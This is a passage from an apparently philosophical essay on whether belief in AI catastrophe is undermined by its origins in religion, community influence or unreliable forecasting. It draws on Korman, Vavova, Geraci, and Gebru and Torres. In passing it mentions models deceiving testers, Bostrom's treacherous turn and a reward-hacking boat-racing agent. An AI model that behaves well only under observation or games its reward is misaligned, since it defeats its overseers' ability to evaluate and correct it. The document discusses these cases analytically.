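A belief can also be safe when the person ought to give it up. Korman and Locke (2020), in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, imagine that Jack sees a streak in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible. He believes that a proton caused it, because some Martians told him that protons cause such streaks. He then learns that the Martians have never done any physics, and that they said "proton" because a deep law of Martian psychology makes them like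 the sound of the word. Protons do cause such streaks, by a law of nature, and the Martians were bound to say so. Jack therefore couldn't easily have been wrong, but he should obviously stop relying on what they told him.

Suppose AI is bound to end in catastrophe, and a man was bound to expect this because he grew up in a sect that expects every invention to do so. He couldn't easily have been wrong either, but his grounds are no better than Jack's. So a critic of AI-risk belief doesn't have to show that believers could easily have been mistaken.

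### Explanatory connection

Korman and Locke think Jack should give up his belief simply because he now knows it has nothing to do with what causes the streaks. They think such a discovery undermines a belief directly, whether or not it also shows the belief to be insensitive or unsafe. In its simplest version, their standard would require a person to give up a belief once she accepts that the fact doesn't help explain why she holds it and that her holding it doesn't help explain the fact.

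Like Joyce's principle, this standard would rule out every forecast. In Korman's example, people are justified in expecting the sun to rise tomorrow, even though they know that tomorrow's sunrise can't explain why they expect it today. Since good and bad forecasts alike fail this standard, failing it doesn't count against belief in AI risk.

An obvious repair is to look for a common cause. Suppose you see a fire in the fireplace and believe that smoke is coming out of the chimney. The fire explains both the smoke and your belief, even though the smoke doesn't explain your belief. In a good forecast, present facts would likewise explain both the belief and the predicted event, as with the sailor and the storm.

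Korman and Locke consider this repair and reject it because of a second story about Jack. This time he learns by ordinary means that someone has just fired a proton through the chamber. Without looking, he concludes that the chamber contains a streak. The proton explains both the streak and his belief. But he inferred the streak from the proton by relying on what the Martians told him, so he still ought to withhold judgement.

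Some believers in AI risk could be in Jack's position. Suppose a man follows AI news closely and knows how quickly the systems are improving. He expects a catastrophe because he also believes that creators always lose control of what they create, an idea he absorbed from stories about golems and Frankenstein's monster. If the catastrophe happens, the progress he read about will help to explain both the event and his belief in it, so he meets the common-cause standard. But he relied on the stories to infer catastrophe from progress. A critic who noticed this would have found a real weakness in his reasoning, even though his beliefs about AI systems themselves are all accurate.

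Korman's own repair deals with this case better. He allows a belief to lack a direct connection to the fact it is about if it rests on other beliefs that support it, and the person doesn't doubt that those beliefs are connected to the facts they are about. You expect the sun to rise tomorrow because you believe that it rose today, yesterday and the day before, and you believe those things because it did rise. I believe that my email is in your inbox because I believe that I clicked "send", and I believe that because I clicked it. Once the man with the golems realises where his general rule came from, he can no longer rely on it, and without it his knowledge of AI progress doesn't give him reason to expect a catastrophe.

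In their joint paper, Korman and Locke proposed a looser requirement, that a belief only be connected to some facts about its subject. Past observations of smoke and chimneys would then support a belief about smoke now. Korman and Locke admitted that this requirement has trouble with beliefs about the future, and Killoren (2021) develops the problem in *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke*. Scientists believe that the sun will burn out in about five billion years. This belief passes if its subject is physics, but if its subject is the distant future, no fact about that subject explains it, and scientists would have to give it up. One could accept any belief that passes under *some* description of its subject, but Killoren finds a description under which moral beliefs pass too, which Korman and Locke wanted to prevent. Belief in AI risk also has several subjects, including computing,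 the future and the end of the world.

Korman's repair also has a limit. An astrologer may know where the planets are, and know it because the planets are there. Her predictions are still worthless, because the planets' positions don't indicate who will fall in love next week. Tracing her beliefs about the planets to their causes wouldn't reveal this problem. We would have to check how often predictions like hers come true.

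### Reliability, and a hundred technologies

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, such as perception, memory or good reasoning, rather than wishful thinking or guesswork. He did not say exactly what proportion of the beliefs a process produces must be true, but it has to be well above half.

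This proportion is misleading for warnings about rare disasters. Suppose 10 of 100 new technologies will be catastrophic. Process A predicts disaster for all 100. Process B predicts disaster for 8 of the 10 catastrophic ones and 9 of the 90 harmless ones.

| | Warnings about the 10 catastrophic technologies | Warnings about the 90 harmless technologies | Chance of catastrophe, given a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
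| Process A | 10 | 90 | 10 in 100, or 10% |
| Process B | 8 | 9 | 8 in 17, or 47% |

A warning from A leaves the chance of catastrophe at 10%, because A would warn about anything. A warning from B raises it to 47%, because B is eight times as likely to warn about a catastrophic technology (80%) as about a harmless one (10%). By Bayes' rule, B's warning therefore turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 8 to 9. If B gives no warning, the chance falls to 2 in 83, or about 2%.

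More than half of B's warnings are false alarms, so they count as unreliable by Goldman's proportion. A third process that never warned about anything would be right 90 times out of 100 but would miss every catastrophe. A warning is informative if the process behind it responds differently to dangerous and harmless technologies, and B distinguishes them well. B's warnings are also good enough to support belief in AI risk, because that belief requires only a substantial chance of catastrophe.

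Suppose a woman puts the chance of catastrophe from some technology at 47% because she trusts a warning that she thinks came from source B, and then learns that it came from A. She should return to the base rate of 10%, the proportion of such technologies that are catastrophic. She shouldn't go down to zero, because if she treated every warning from A as proof of safety, she would be wrong about all 10 dangerous technologies.

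She may only suspect that the source is A. If she thinks A and B equally likely before she hears the warning, one might expect her to end up about halfway between 10% and 47%. In fact she should end up much lower:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.08}{0.5 \times 1.00 + 0.5 \times 0.17} = \frac{0.09}{0.585} \approx 15\%$$

The top line is the chance that she hears a warning and the technology is catastrophic, and the bottom line is the chance that she hears a warning at all. A always warns, while B warns about only 17 technologies in 100, so hearing a warning makes it more likely that she is listening to A.

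This result favours the critics of AI-risk belief, because they can seriously weaken a warning without proving that its source is indiscriminate. But someone assessing the warning can find out whether it deserves more weight by checking what the source predicted about other technologies. A person who expected disaster from mobile phones, the millennium bug and the Large Hadron Collider may well be using something like process A, while a person who was relaxed about all three and fears only AI is not.

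### The epistemic premise for a forecast

A critic of AI-risk belief therefore needs the epistemic premise that the process behind the belief would have produced it regardless of the evidence about AI systems. This version of the premise can distinguish good forecasts from bad ones, because it concerns evidence that exists now rather than an event that hasn't happened. It also avoids the problem with sensitivity, because people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous can often agree on what evidence would be reassuring, and can then ask whether it would have reassured a believer.

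Evidence has to include arguments here, because someone who became worried in 2005 had few capable AI systems to observe and relied mostly on reasoning about what a very intelligent machine would do. She was reasoning rather than rationalising if she would have worried less had a step in that reasoning turned out to be wrong.

Probability theory supplies a more exact check. If *H* is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe and *E* is a possible test result, then

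$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not-}E)\,P(H \mid \text{not-}E)$$

A person's present confidence has to be an average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. Suppose she puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that testers will catch a new model deceiving them. If catching it would raise her confidence in catastrophe to 48%, not catching it has to lower her confidence to 28%.

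A believer in Bostrom's treacherous turn can accept this. He thinks a machine is likely to behave well under test whether or not it is hostile, so good behaviour should reassure him only a little. But he can't consistently say that bad behaviour would alarm him and good behaviour shouldn't reassure him at all. If he becomes more frightened whatever the test shows, the epistemic premise is true of him. It is also true of an optimist who takes every good result as proof of safety and dismisses every bad one as a publicity stunt.

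### The generality problem

To apply any of this, one has to know which process produced a belief, but that process can be described in many ways. Conee and Feldman (1998) pressed this objection against Goldman's theory in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. He has used perception, or more specifically vision, or more specifically still the visual recognition of a maple tree in good light. These processes produce true beliefs at different rates, and it isn't clear which of them determines whether his belief is justified.

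Whether the process behind a belief in AI risk counts as unreliable depends heavily on how that process is described. For example, an engineer at an AI company might read the arguments, find them convincing and warn the public.

- Critics may file his warning under apocalyptic prophecy, where every dated prediction of the end has failed. This record is slightly unfair to prophets of extinction, since nobody could have survived to write down a success, but prophets of paradise have no such excuse.
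- Someone else may file it under warnings by a technology's own builders, where the record is mixed. Alexander Fleming warned in 1945 that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria, and it did. In 1974 Paul Berg and other biologists warned that some experiments in combining DNA might create dangerous organisms. No such disaster has followed, though the precautions they asked for may be part of the reason.
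- The engineer himself may say that he drew an inference from published arguments. This covers the astronomers who worked out where to look for Neptune and also the inventors of perpetual-motion machines, so its overall record says almost nothing about him.

Describing the belief-forming process as narrowly as possible doesn't help. If the process is "AI builders warning about superhuman AI", there are no cases with known outcomes from which to measure a success rate. If the description fits only this one belief, the success rate is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false, so we would need to know whether the belief is true before we could judge the process.

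The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to solve the problem. One is to see how ordinary people describe the process. Martin Jönsson showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed on which verb described how each character did so. But people who disagree about AI risk also disagree about whether to call it prophecy or inference, so this approach won't settle their dispute.

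James Beebe's proposal is more useful. Roughly, one starts with a broad description of the process and keeps dividing it as long as the division affects how often the process is right. Sock color doesn't affect this, so it doesn't justify a separate category. Having evidence that other people can check probably does affect how often predictions of disaster are right. If so, anyone who puts the engineer in the same category as the prophets has stopped dividing too early. But if someone counted past predictions of catastrophe and found that those with checkable evidence came true no more often than the rest, the critics would be right to group the engineer with the prophets.

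Goldman later suggested that we can sometimes judge a process reliable without describing it. His example is Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her shots at basketball. A friend who watches her can tell that she has a reliable technique without being able to say what it is. Likewise, if someone has made many forecasts about AI, their record may be a better guide to their reliability than an argument about what type of forecaster they are. Such a record will mostly cover events within a few years, so it is weaker evidence about their forecasts of more distant events.

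Track records also go out of date. Weather forecasts are better than they were twenty years ago, and the philosopher Matthew Frise has asked which years should count when we judge whether a belief based on a forecast is justified. A person who warned about intelligent machines in 1965 could only imagine them, while someone who warns about them today can experiment on systems that write software and hold conversations. It would therefore be odd to judge both by the same average track record.

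### "The AI messiah"

The generality problem arises, though not by name, in *The AI messiah* (Briggs, 2022), an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares the case for AI-safety research with religion. Briggs imagines a man who announces that God is coming to Earth, perhaps in 200 years but possibly in 20. The man says that people will live in heaven on Earth if they have prepared properly, and will die or worse if they haven't. Briggs thinks that most arguments for spending heavily on AI alignment have this form. He gives such arguments "very close to zero weight" because people have made many claims like this and all have been wrong. He also wouldn't be much moved by surveys of experts from the community that makes the claim.

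One reader replied with a broader category, "claims of sudden, enormous change", which includes some important predictions that came true. A physicist in 1942 who said that atomic weapons were coming would have sounded just as strange, and so would a doctor in January 2020 who wanted to lock down a whole province. In 1519 an Aztec ruler could have dismissed reports of strangers in giant boats because his priests' predictions had always failed. Briggs answered that he meant something narrower, the arrival of a godlike being who brings paradise to those who have prepared and death to those who haven't.

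The choice between these categories can matter more than anything about the person giving the warning. If 10% of the claims in a category are true, a warning from process B raises the chance that a claim is true to 47%. If only one claim in a thousand is true, the same warning raises that chance to about 0.8%. So two people can agree on how reliable a source is and still disagree about whether to worry.

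Briggs defines his category by what people predict, not by how they came to predict it. That makes his argument a legitimate induction, but it doesn't establish that AI-risk belief comes from a process like the prophets'. Another reader illustrated this by adding to Briggs's story. In this version, the man can show that praying to the approaching god already works, that companies are making billions from industrial prayer, and that the prayers are becoming more effective every year. His announcement has the same form as before, but ignoring him would be reckless. The original man was easy to dismiss mainly because he had no evidence to show.

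The number of past failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. As the reader with the Aztec example pointed out, most religions don't predict a returning saviour who transforms the world, and many of the predictions people remember come from Christianity or cultures it influenced. A hundred predictions copied from one source are much weaker evidence about a new prediction than a hundred independent ones.

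A reader who planned to work on AI safety said he trusted his community's conclusions because its members think for a long time, invite criticism and practise estimating probabilities. If that is accurate, it is a reason to treat the community differently from other groups. But members of many groups with strange beliefs would describe themselves similarly, so an outsider would want to see how the community's earlier forecasts turned out.

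Briggs later said he would put the point differently. He was just as convinced that claims about a messianic AI were very likely wrong. But he thought people from cultures strongly influenced by the Bible might use such language whenever they want to express large hopes and fears, and he didn't think anyone should infer from this that they can be complacent about AI. His category includes the promise of paradise, which belief in AI risk does not, so the category's long record of failure was always a better reason to doubt that AI will bring paradise than to doubt that it is dangerous.

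## Beliefs that depend on where one was taught

In 1961 G. A. Cohen, who later became a leading political philosopher, had to choose between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. One of his teachers in Montreal told him that Harvard's W. V. Quine was a much better philosopher than Oxford's A. J. Ayer. Cohen had no opinion about that, and chose Oxford because moving to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts.

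At Oxford, Cohen learned to ask whether a truth was analytic, meaning true because of what its words mean, or synthetic, meaning true for some more substantial reason. "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic if anything is. "All bachelors are tetchy and demanding" may be just as true, but not because of what "bachelor" means. In his second year, Cohen read a famous article in which Quine denied that there are any analytic truths. He didn't want Quine to be right, but he didn't want to believe anything just because he wanted to. He worked hard at Quine's arguments and decided they were bad.

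Most philosophers of Cohen's generation who studied at Harvard came to the opposite conclusion. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), Cohen says he can't believe this is an accident. He thinks the students in each place found the local arguments especially impressive because they heard them in person, from people they knew. So in some sense he believes in the distinction because he went to Oxford. He finds this disturbing, since having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

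Cohen had thought carefully about the question, but so had the people at Harvard. He probably heard a deeper case for the distinction at Oxford than anyone heard at Harvard, but a Harvard student probably heard an equally deep case against it, so this doesn't help him. Someone brought up to believe that the Earth is round is in a better position. She would have believed it was flat if flat-earthers had raised her, but she can explain why her grounds are better than theirs.

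Cohen compares his upbringing in a communist family to a religious one, including the hymns, some of which had gospel tunes. One might expect political and religious beliefs to depend on upbringing, and the Oxford case persuaded him that dry theoretical beliefs do too.

### When an influence is a reason for doubt

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, calls a factor an irrelevant influence on a person's belief if it influenced the belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The same fact can be irrelevant to one belief and relevant to another. Elise's birth in San Francisco may have influenced her opinions about gay rights without bearing on whether they are correct, but it obviously bears on what her friends should believe about where she was born.

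As Kahane pointed out, every belief has some influence of this kind behind it, so these influences can't all be damaging. But some clearly are. A woman who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, for example, should stop trusting that belief. To explain the difference, Vavova imagines an experiment she calls "Primed".

Suppose you watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. You know nothing about the subject, but you find the data so overwhelming that you get your grandmother a puppy, even though she hates animals. Then the experimenters email you to say that they hid subliminal cues in the video for half the subjects, to make them find the data compelling, and that everyone in that half did. The other half saw a video without the cues and read the same data. The experimenters can't tell you which group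 you were in.

You could reply that pet therapy works and you believe it works, so you must have been lucky enough to be in the unprimed group. Vavova calls this a terrible way to dismiss the email, though one of the experimenters could reasonably argue the same way about herself. She knows that somebody might have primed her, just as she knows that she might be adopted, but she has no particular reason to think so, whereas you have learned that there is a 50% chance you were primed.

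Suppose that the data, properly read, make it 90% likely that pet therapy works, and that a primed reading is worth nothing, which leaves you at 50%. With an even chance of having been primed, your confidence should be

$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.50 = 0.70$$

If there were a 30% chance that you had been primed, your confidence should be 78%, and if there were a 70% chance, it should be 62%. Even a fairly small chance of priming should therefore lower your confidence, but it doesn't cancel everything you learned from the data.

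Even 70% may be too high. As with the warning that might have come from process A, being convinced is some evidence that your belief came from the less reliable source. If primed readers find all such studies convincing and clear-headed readers find only half of them convincing, your confidence should be about 63%.

Vavova turns the lesson into a rule, the Good Independent Reason Principle. If you have good independent grounds for suspecting that you are mistaken about something, the rule requires you to adjust your confidence in it to match the strength of those grounds, as far as you can. She uses "mistaken" to cover being irrational, overconfident or unreliable, as well as having a false belief. She adds "as far as you can" because you can't correct for an influence without some idea of how it affected you.

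The reason has to be independent of the disputed belief and of the arguments and evidence for it. In "Primed", you can't show that you judged the data well by rereading it and still finding it overwhelming, because it would also seem overwhelming if you had been primed. But you could check your judgment by giving the data to a friend who never saw the video.

Similarly, Cohen can't argue that Oxford must be the better place to study because it taught him the correct view of the distinction. According to Vavova, he had always regarded the two universities as equally good places to learn philosophy. Since at least one of them had misled its students, he had reason to think it might be Oxford. He would have had less to worry about if Quine had been charismatic and Ayer dull, because Harvard's students would then have been more likely than Oxford's to be swayed by their teacher's personality.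 He could even have learned about such effects in a psychology class at Oxford, because the class would have been unrelated to the distinction.

Under a stricter rule, people would have to give up any belief unless they had independent reason to think themselves reliable about it. Vavova rejects this rule because it leads to general scepticism. Someone who doubts all her beliefs at once has nothing left to check them with. Vavova's own rule applies only when there is evidence of error, which makes it possible to follow but also rather lenient on people who never look into how they came by their opinions.

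### Whether the worry is really about disagreement

Roger White thinks that discoveries like Cohen's don't undermine a belief by themselves. He thinks Cohen should instead be bothered that intelligent people who know the same arguments disagree with him. White then imagines that Harvard has no graduate students, but that Cohen has good reason to think any students it did have would reject the distinction. He agrees that Cohen should still worry, but thinks that any plausible explanation of why, such as that able professors can make a strong case for a false view, leads back to disagreement. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, also argues that if such discoveries ever undermine a belief, they do so because of disagreement.

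Vavova replies that people could have disagreed about any belief, so merely possible disagreement can't explain why some beliefs are more open to doubt than others. She also points out that an influence can give reason for doubt even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator brainwashed everyone, a citizen who found out would have reason to doubt what she had been made to believe, even though all her neighbours believed it too. Disagreement can also occur without a biasing influence, as when two people get different answers to a sum, probably because one of them made a mistake. She concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of error.

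The dictator example seems to show that Vavova is right, but White is right about much of what troubled Cohen. If Harvard's philosophers had all agreed with Oxford's, Cohen would have had little reason to suspect that his teachers' charm had misled him. The two views also have similar implications in most real cases. Suppose a group has driven out everyone who disagreed with it. On Vavova's view, this is a sign that something other than the arguments keeps the members in agreement. Mogensen can say that the missing critics still count, because he accepts that disagreement can matter when only an arbitrary circumstance has prevented it.

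In *Permission to Believe* (2014), Schoenfield thinks the same evidence sometimes permits more than one rational conclusion, because people can have different but equally reasonable standards for assessing it. For example, palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs may all be rational. In such cases, she argues, learning that your community caused your belief doesn't require you to become much less confident. Vavova answers that people can also violate their own standards, and that an irrelevant influence may be a sign that they have.

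Forecasts about AI could well be among Schoenfield's cases, since one careful person may rely more on theoretical arguments and another on how past predictions turned out. But a believer in AI risk who takes comfort from this has to accept that someone who dismisses the risk may be just as rational.

### Adam's party

White uses the example of Adam's party to distinguish two ways a group can come to share a belief. If the guests persuade one another of the belief at the party, the party explains why they hold it. If Adam invites only people who already hold it, the party explains why they are together but not why any of them believes it.

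Nearly everyone in a group can believe something without the group having made them believe it. Cohen's belief did come from Oxford, since he arrived knowing little about its philosophy and had chosen it in order to live in Europe. If students had chosen Oxford because they already accepted the distinction, their agreement would have been no reason to suspect their teachers.

Many groups do both. People come because they are curious, those who are persuaded stay, and the rest leave. Those who stay mostly see others who were persuaded, so they may think the arguments convince everyone who hears them, when they convince perhaps one person in five. For the same reason, a survey of experts is hard to interpret if people mostly enter the field because they already hold the opinion being surveyed.

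### Yarandi's grey cases

In "Primed", you know exactly how likely it is that something distorted your judgement. People seldom know this about their teachers or parents. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi (2023) discusses what he calls grey cases, in which an influence is worrying but isn't enough to make someone give up the belief.

His main example is Silvia, a historian of medicine who considers herself apolitical but whose parent was a prominent communist. Her research group finds confidential documents showing that the Soviet Union stopped an outbreak of plague from spreading in the late 1930s. A friend who hasn't read the documents tells her not to trust her judgement of them, because her upbringing may have given her an unconscious sympathy for communists.

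Yarandi thinks that Silvia can keep her belief but has a reason to investigate further. She could try to find out how much her upbringing affects her judgement, though this may be difficult. She could also look for other evidence of the outbreak, or show the documents to people with a different upbringing and see whether they are convinced. He thinks that such a reason makes an inquiry advisable but not required, so nobody could fault Silvia's thinking if she lost interest and never checked. That seems acceptable for a private opinion about Soviet medicine but much less so for someone who advises a government about AI, and Yarandi allows that a person's job may require more.

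Yarandi also describes Dan, who rejects the idea that the Sun goes round the Earth partly because his abusive father believed it. Dan later takes a doctorate in astronomy, and Yarandi thinks his evidence is then so strong that he has nothing to worry about. Dan can also point to astronomers without abusive fathers who have reached the same conclusion, so he doesn't have to rely on his own reading of the evidence for the disputed belief, which Vavova's rule may seem to forbid.

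### Two newcomers to the question of AI risk

Suppose two equally able school friends, Ruth and Colin, have no opinion about AI when they leave for university. Ruth's flatmate takes her to a meeting of the local effective altruism group, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. She makes friends there and begins reading LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist movement, which tries to improve how people reason. She comes to put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. Colin studies computing in a department whose lecturers regard the idea of such a catastrophe as science fiction, and he puts the chance at 1%. Each has read the other side's arguments and has answers to them. Each also knows that they would probably hold the other's opinion if they had changed places.

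If Ruth and Colin think the two settings are equally good places to learn about the future of AI, they are in Cohen's position. Ruth can't argue that her friends must be good judges because they saw the danger early, since that assumes what she and Colin disagree about. For the same reason, Colin can't argue that his lecturers must be good judges because they kept calm.

Unless they find some other reason to trust one setting more, each should move towards the other. If they give both estimates equal weight, they will meet at about 10%. A one-in-ten chance of losing everything is still substantial, so Ruth keeps her belief in AI risk and Colin has to acquire it. In general, someone who believes a risk is substantial can doubt their own judgement a good deal and still believe it, but someone who is confident that the risk is negligible cannot. Ruth shouldn't be complacent, though, because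 any sect could raise its neighbours' estimates in the same way by announcing that doom is 99% certain. She and Colin first need to ask whether a group deserves equal weight.

Ruth would have reason for more doubt than this only if she learned something about her group comparable to the experimenters' email. She might discover that newcomers' opinions depend on which friends they make and hardly at all on which arguments they read. Or she might find that members who move to another city for work usually stop believing within a year, without hearing a new objection. It would also be a bad sign if the group accepted weak arguments for danger as readily as strong ones. Vavova suggests that charismatic personalities may have more power in small, concentrated communities, so Ruth should be more suspicious if everyone she knows learned about AI from the same two or three writers.

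She should also ask whether she already held the belief when she joined the group. If she had worried about AI for years and joined to find people who shared her concern, she should look for the belief's cause elsewhere. If she arrived undecided, as in this story, she should find out what happened to the other undecided people who came that year, including those who stopped coming. The ones who left may have had good objections that she never heard.

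Colin would have more reason for doubt if he learned that his lecturers had never read the arguments they laughed at, or that students kept quiet about AI risk for fear of looking foolish. The department's past forecasts would be even more informative. If the same lecturers were just as sure ten years ago that no machine would write useful software or hold a fluent conversation in their lifetimes, he would have evidence that they underestimate AI's future abilities, and that evidence would not depend on the arguments about catastrophe.

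Colin does have one advantage over Cohen, who never thought that Oxford had given him special insight. A computing degree teaches people how AI systems work, which is an independent reason to trust Colin about what today's systems can do. It is a weaker reason to trust him about systems far more capable than any his lecturers have built or studied. Ruth may say that her friends practise forecasting with explicit probabilities, which would count in their favour if they have tracked their accuracy and it has been good.

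Ruth and Colin also have interests at stake. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip discusses people such as a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft. The billionaire is sincere and his arguments may be sophisticated, but the belief suits him so well that his interests have probably influenced his thinking. Ruth's belief makes her friends' work seem momentous and may lead to a job. Colin's belief lets him build AI systems for a large salary with a clear conscience.

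Worsnip also gives the example of a religious philosopher who argues that irrelevant influences don't matter, which is a convenient belief for her. Ruth may similarly be attracted to the charge of genetic fallacy because it excuses her from thinking about her flatmate. If Colin likes to call AI-risk belief a religion, he might notice that this excuses him from reading more about it.

Given what they have learned so far, Ruth and Colin are both in a grey case, so they can do what Yarandi recommends to Silvia. They could each write out their reasoning and give both accounts to someone who learned about risk elsewhere, such as an engineer who inspects dams. If the engineer stops at the same step in Ruth's argument that Colin always objected to, Ruth will have a reason to doubt it that doesn't come from Colin's department. If the engineer finds that step obvious, Colin should ask himself why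 he resisted it.

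## Whether ideas about dangerous AI descend from religion

Ruth can find out what became of the other students who joined her group that year, but she has no way to learn what she would think about AI if she had grown up in a civilisation without the Book of Revelation. Critics who trace AI-risk belief to religion usually mean this wider cultural influence, so their evidence is mostly historical.

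Asking where a belief came from can mean asking who first had the idea, how a particular person came to believe it, or why that person still does. The idea of a black hole goes back to 1783, when John Michell, an English clergyman, worked out from Newton's theory of gravity that a star could be so massive that no light would escape from it. A man today might have come to believe in black holes because a teacher told him about them when he was twelve, and might still believe in them because astronomers have since published an image of one. He would have to reconsider if the image turned out to be fake, but not if Michell turned out to have been a fraud.

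### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) makes the best-known case that ideas about AI descend from religion. Geraci, a scholar of religion, draws mainly on popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Two years earlier, he had identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: believers feel alienated in this world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

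He finds all three in Moravec and Kurzweil. In their books, the body alienates people because it learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They predict that machines will soon overtake human intelligence, and that people will escape their bodies by copying their minds into computers and living for ever in a virtual world. Even the dead can join them, as simulations accurate enough to count as the same people. Evolution replaces God as the force that makes all this inevitable.

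Geraci (2010) says outright in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* that such beliefs result from the apocalyptic beliefs that pervade Western culture. His best evidence is a comparison with Japan. In Shinto, both manufactured and natural things can be sacred, and priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed early industrial robots. Geraci thinks this background helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life, without the Western story about escaping from the body.

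Comparing Japan with the United States provides only weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many other ways. Geraci also admits that nobody could have predicted from ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots, so the connection is visible only in hindsight. But there was probably some borrowing from religion, since it would be odd for engineers to arrive at the idea of raising the dead by coincidence, and Kurzweil himself calls his work a "spiritual quest".

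They borrowed the hope of heaven, though. Moravec expected intelligent machines to be well behaved, because "antisocial software would sell poorly". Hugo de Garis is the main exception among the writers Geraci discusses. He predicts a war that kills billions, but it is between people who want to build godlike machines and people who want to stop them. So even if Geraci is right about Moravec and Kurzweil, his account doesn't explain where anybody got the idea that a machine might kill us all.

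### The TESCREAL movements

In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a longer lineage. They attributed companies' desire to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do more or less anything a human mind can, to a bundle of seven movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, modern Cosmism adds the colonisation of space, and longtermism makes the distant future a central moral concern.

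According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, they treat eugenicists as the movements' most important ancestors. One was the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. The paper discusses religion mainly as something the movements resemble, because they share an eschatology, a doctrine about how the world ends, that includes both a paradise and a doom.

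One possible ancestor of these ideas, nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, is plainly religious. Its founder, Nikolai Fedorov, was a devout Christian who wanted science to resurrect the dead. Torres mentions these roots in *TESCREAL*, an encyclopedia entry, but says in *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a conversation with Gebru in Truthdig, that their concern is with the modern form of Cosmism set out by the computer scientist Ben Goertzel.

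Other people doubt that the bundle is coherent. RNS's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who calls the idea "highly polemical" and says it ignores other strands in the history of AI. The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan objects to sharing a category with Marc Andreessen. Brennan says that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make everyone immortal.

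Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the lineage, it can't by itself explain belief in AI risk, because it is shared by people who think AGI will probably kill everyone, such as Yudkowsky, and people who think it almost certainly won't, such as Andreessen. Torres says in the Truthdig conversation that the two camps want the same future and differ mainly over that probability.

This history could explain something they share, such as the expectation that machines will become vastly more capable than people. A critic who wants to use the history should focus on that expectation, because the usual argument for AI risk depends on it.

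Torres, the best-known genealogist of these movements, grew up as an evangelical Christian, lost that faith, and says that transhumanism then filled "a religion-shaped hole". They later left transhumanism too and now call themself an apostate, but they still think that the attempt to build a transhumanist future will end in human extinction. They argue in Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology* that people should try to stop it as urgently as they would a killer asteroid. Torres puts much of the blame on the builders' ideology and would reject a good deal of what Yudkowsky says, but they don't think that AGI is safe.

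### Teilhard, omnipotence and the millennium

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, thinks the risks from AI are real and that ideas about them do echo theology. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* begins with Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest who served as a stretcher-bearer in the First World War. Looking at the moon over the trenches, Teilhard reflected that the Earth would one day be just as dead. He came to believe that intelligence would survive by leaving humanity behind. He thought communications were joining the planet into a kind of brain, and that its arrival would require the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind". He compared the new being to a tumour that grows out of humanity and pushes it aside.

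A religious thinker foresaw that a greater intelligence would replace people, and he welcomed the prospect. His ideas could have reached transhumanism through his friend Julian Huxley, who wrote the introduction to the English translation of his main book. This connection is better evidence of descent than a likeness alone, but it again concerns people who look forward to such a future.

The medieval debate about God's omnipotence comes closer to AI risk. Many theologians had taught that the world is rationally ordered and that God had good reason to make everything as it is. Others, first in the Ash'arite school of Islam and later among Franciscans such as William of Ockham, thought this limited God's freedom. They distinguished his ordered power, which is what he has chosen to do, from his absolute power, which is everything he could do. This led to the frightening idea of an agent that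 can do anything and that nobody can predict or hold to human standards. Moynihan sees the same distinction in talk of "aligned" and "unaligned" superintelligence.

The parallel is striking, but he doesn't name anyone in AI who got the idea from Ockham. People can reach it without theology by asking what happens when one party is far stronger than another, as small countries with large neighbours have often had to. The reasons also differ, since Ockham's side argued from God's freedom and AI researchers argue from how hard it is to specify a goal. The researchers can also point to cases. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to circle and hit the same targets without ever finishing the race.

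Moynihan also compares the Christian millennium, a long age of happiness on Earth, with the hope that an aligned AGI will answer every question and end all disagreement. This parallel, like the one with Teilhard, applies to optimists, though some of them also worry that AI could deprive us of this future.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

To decide what such parallels prove, Moynihan goes back to a dispute between two German philosophers. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith traced the modern idea of progress backwards from Marx and Hegel to Augustine and the Bible, and concluded that it was Christian eschatology with God removed. One can set out his argument like this:

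1. Christians believed that history was heading for a fulfilment, because God had promised one.
2. Modern thinkers gave up God but kept the belief that history is heading for a fulfilment.
3. Without God, they have no good grounds for that belief.
4. They claim to rely on reason alone.
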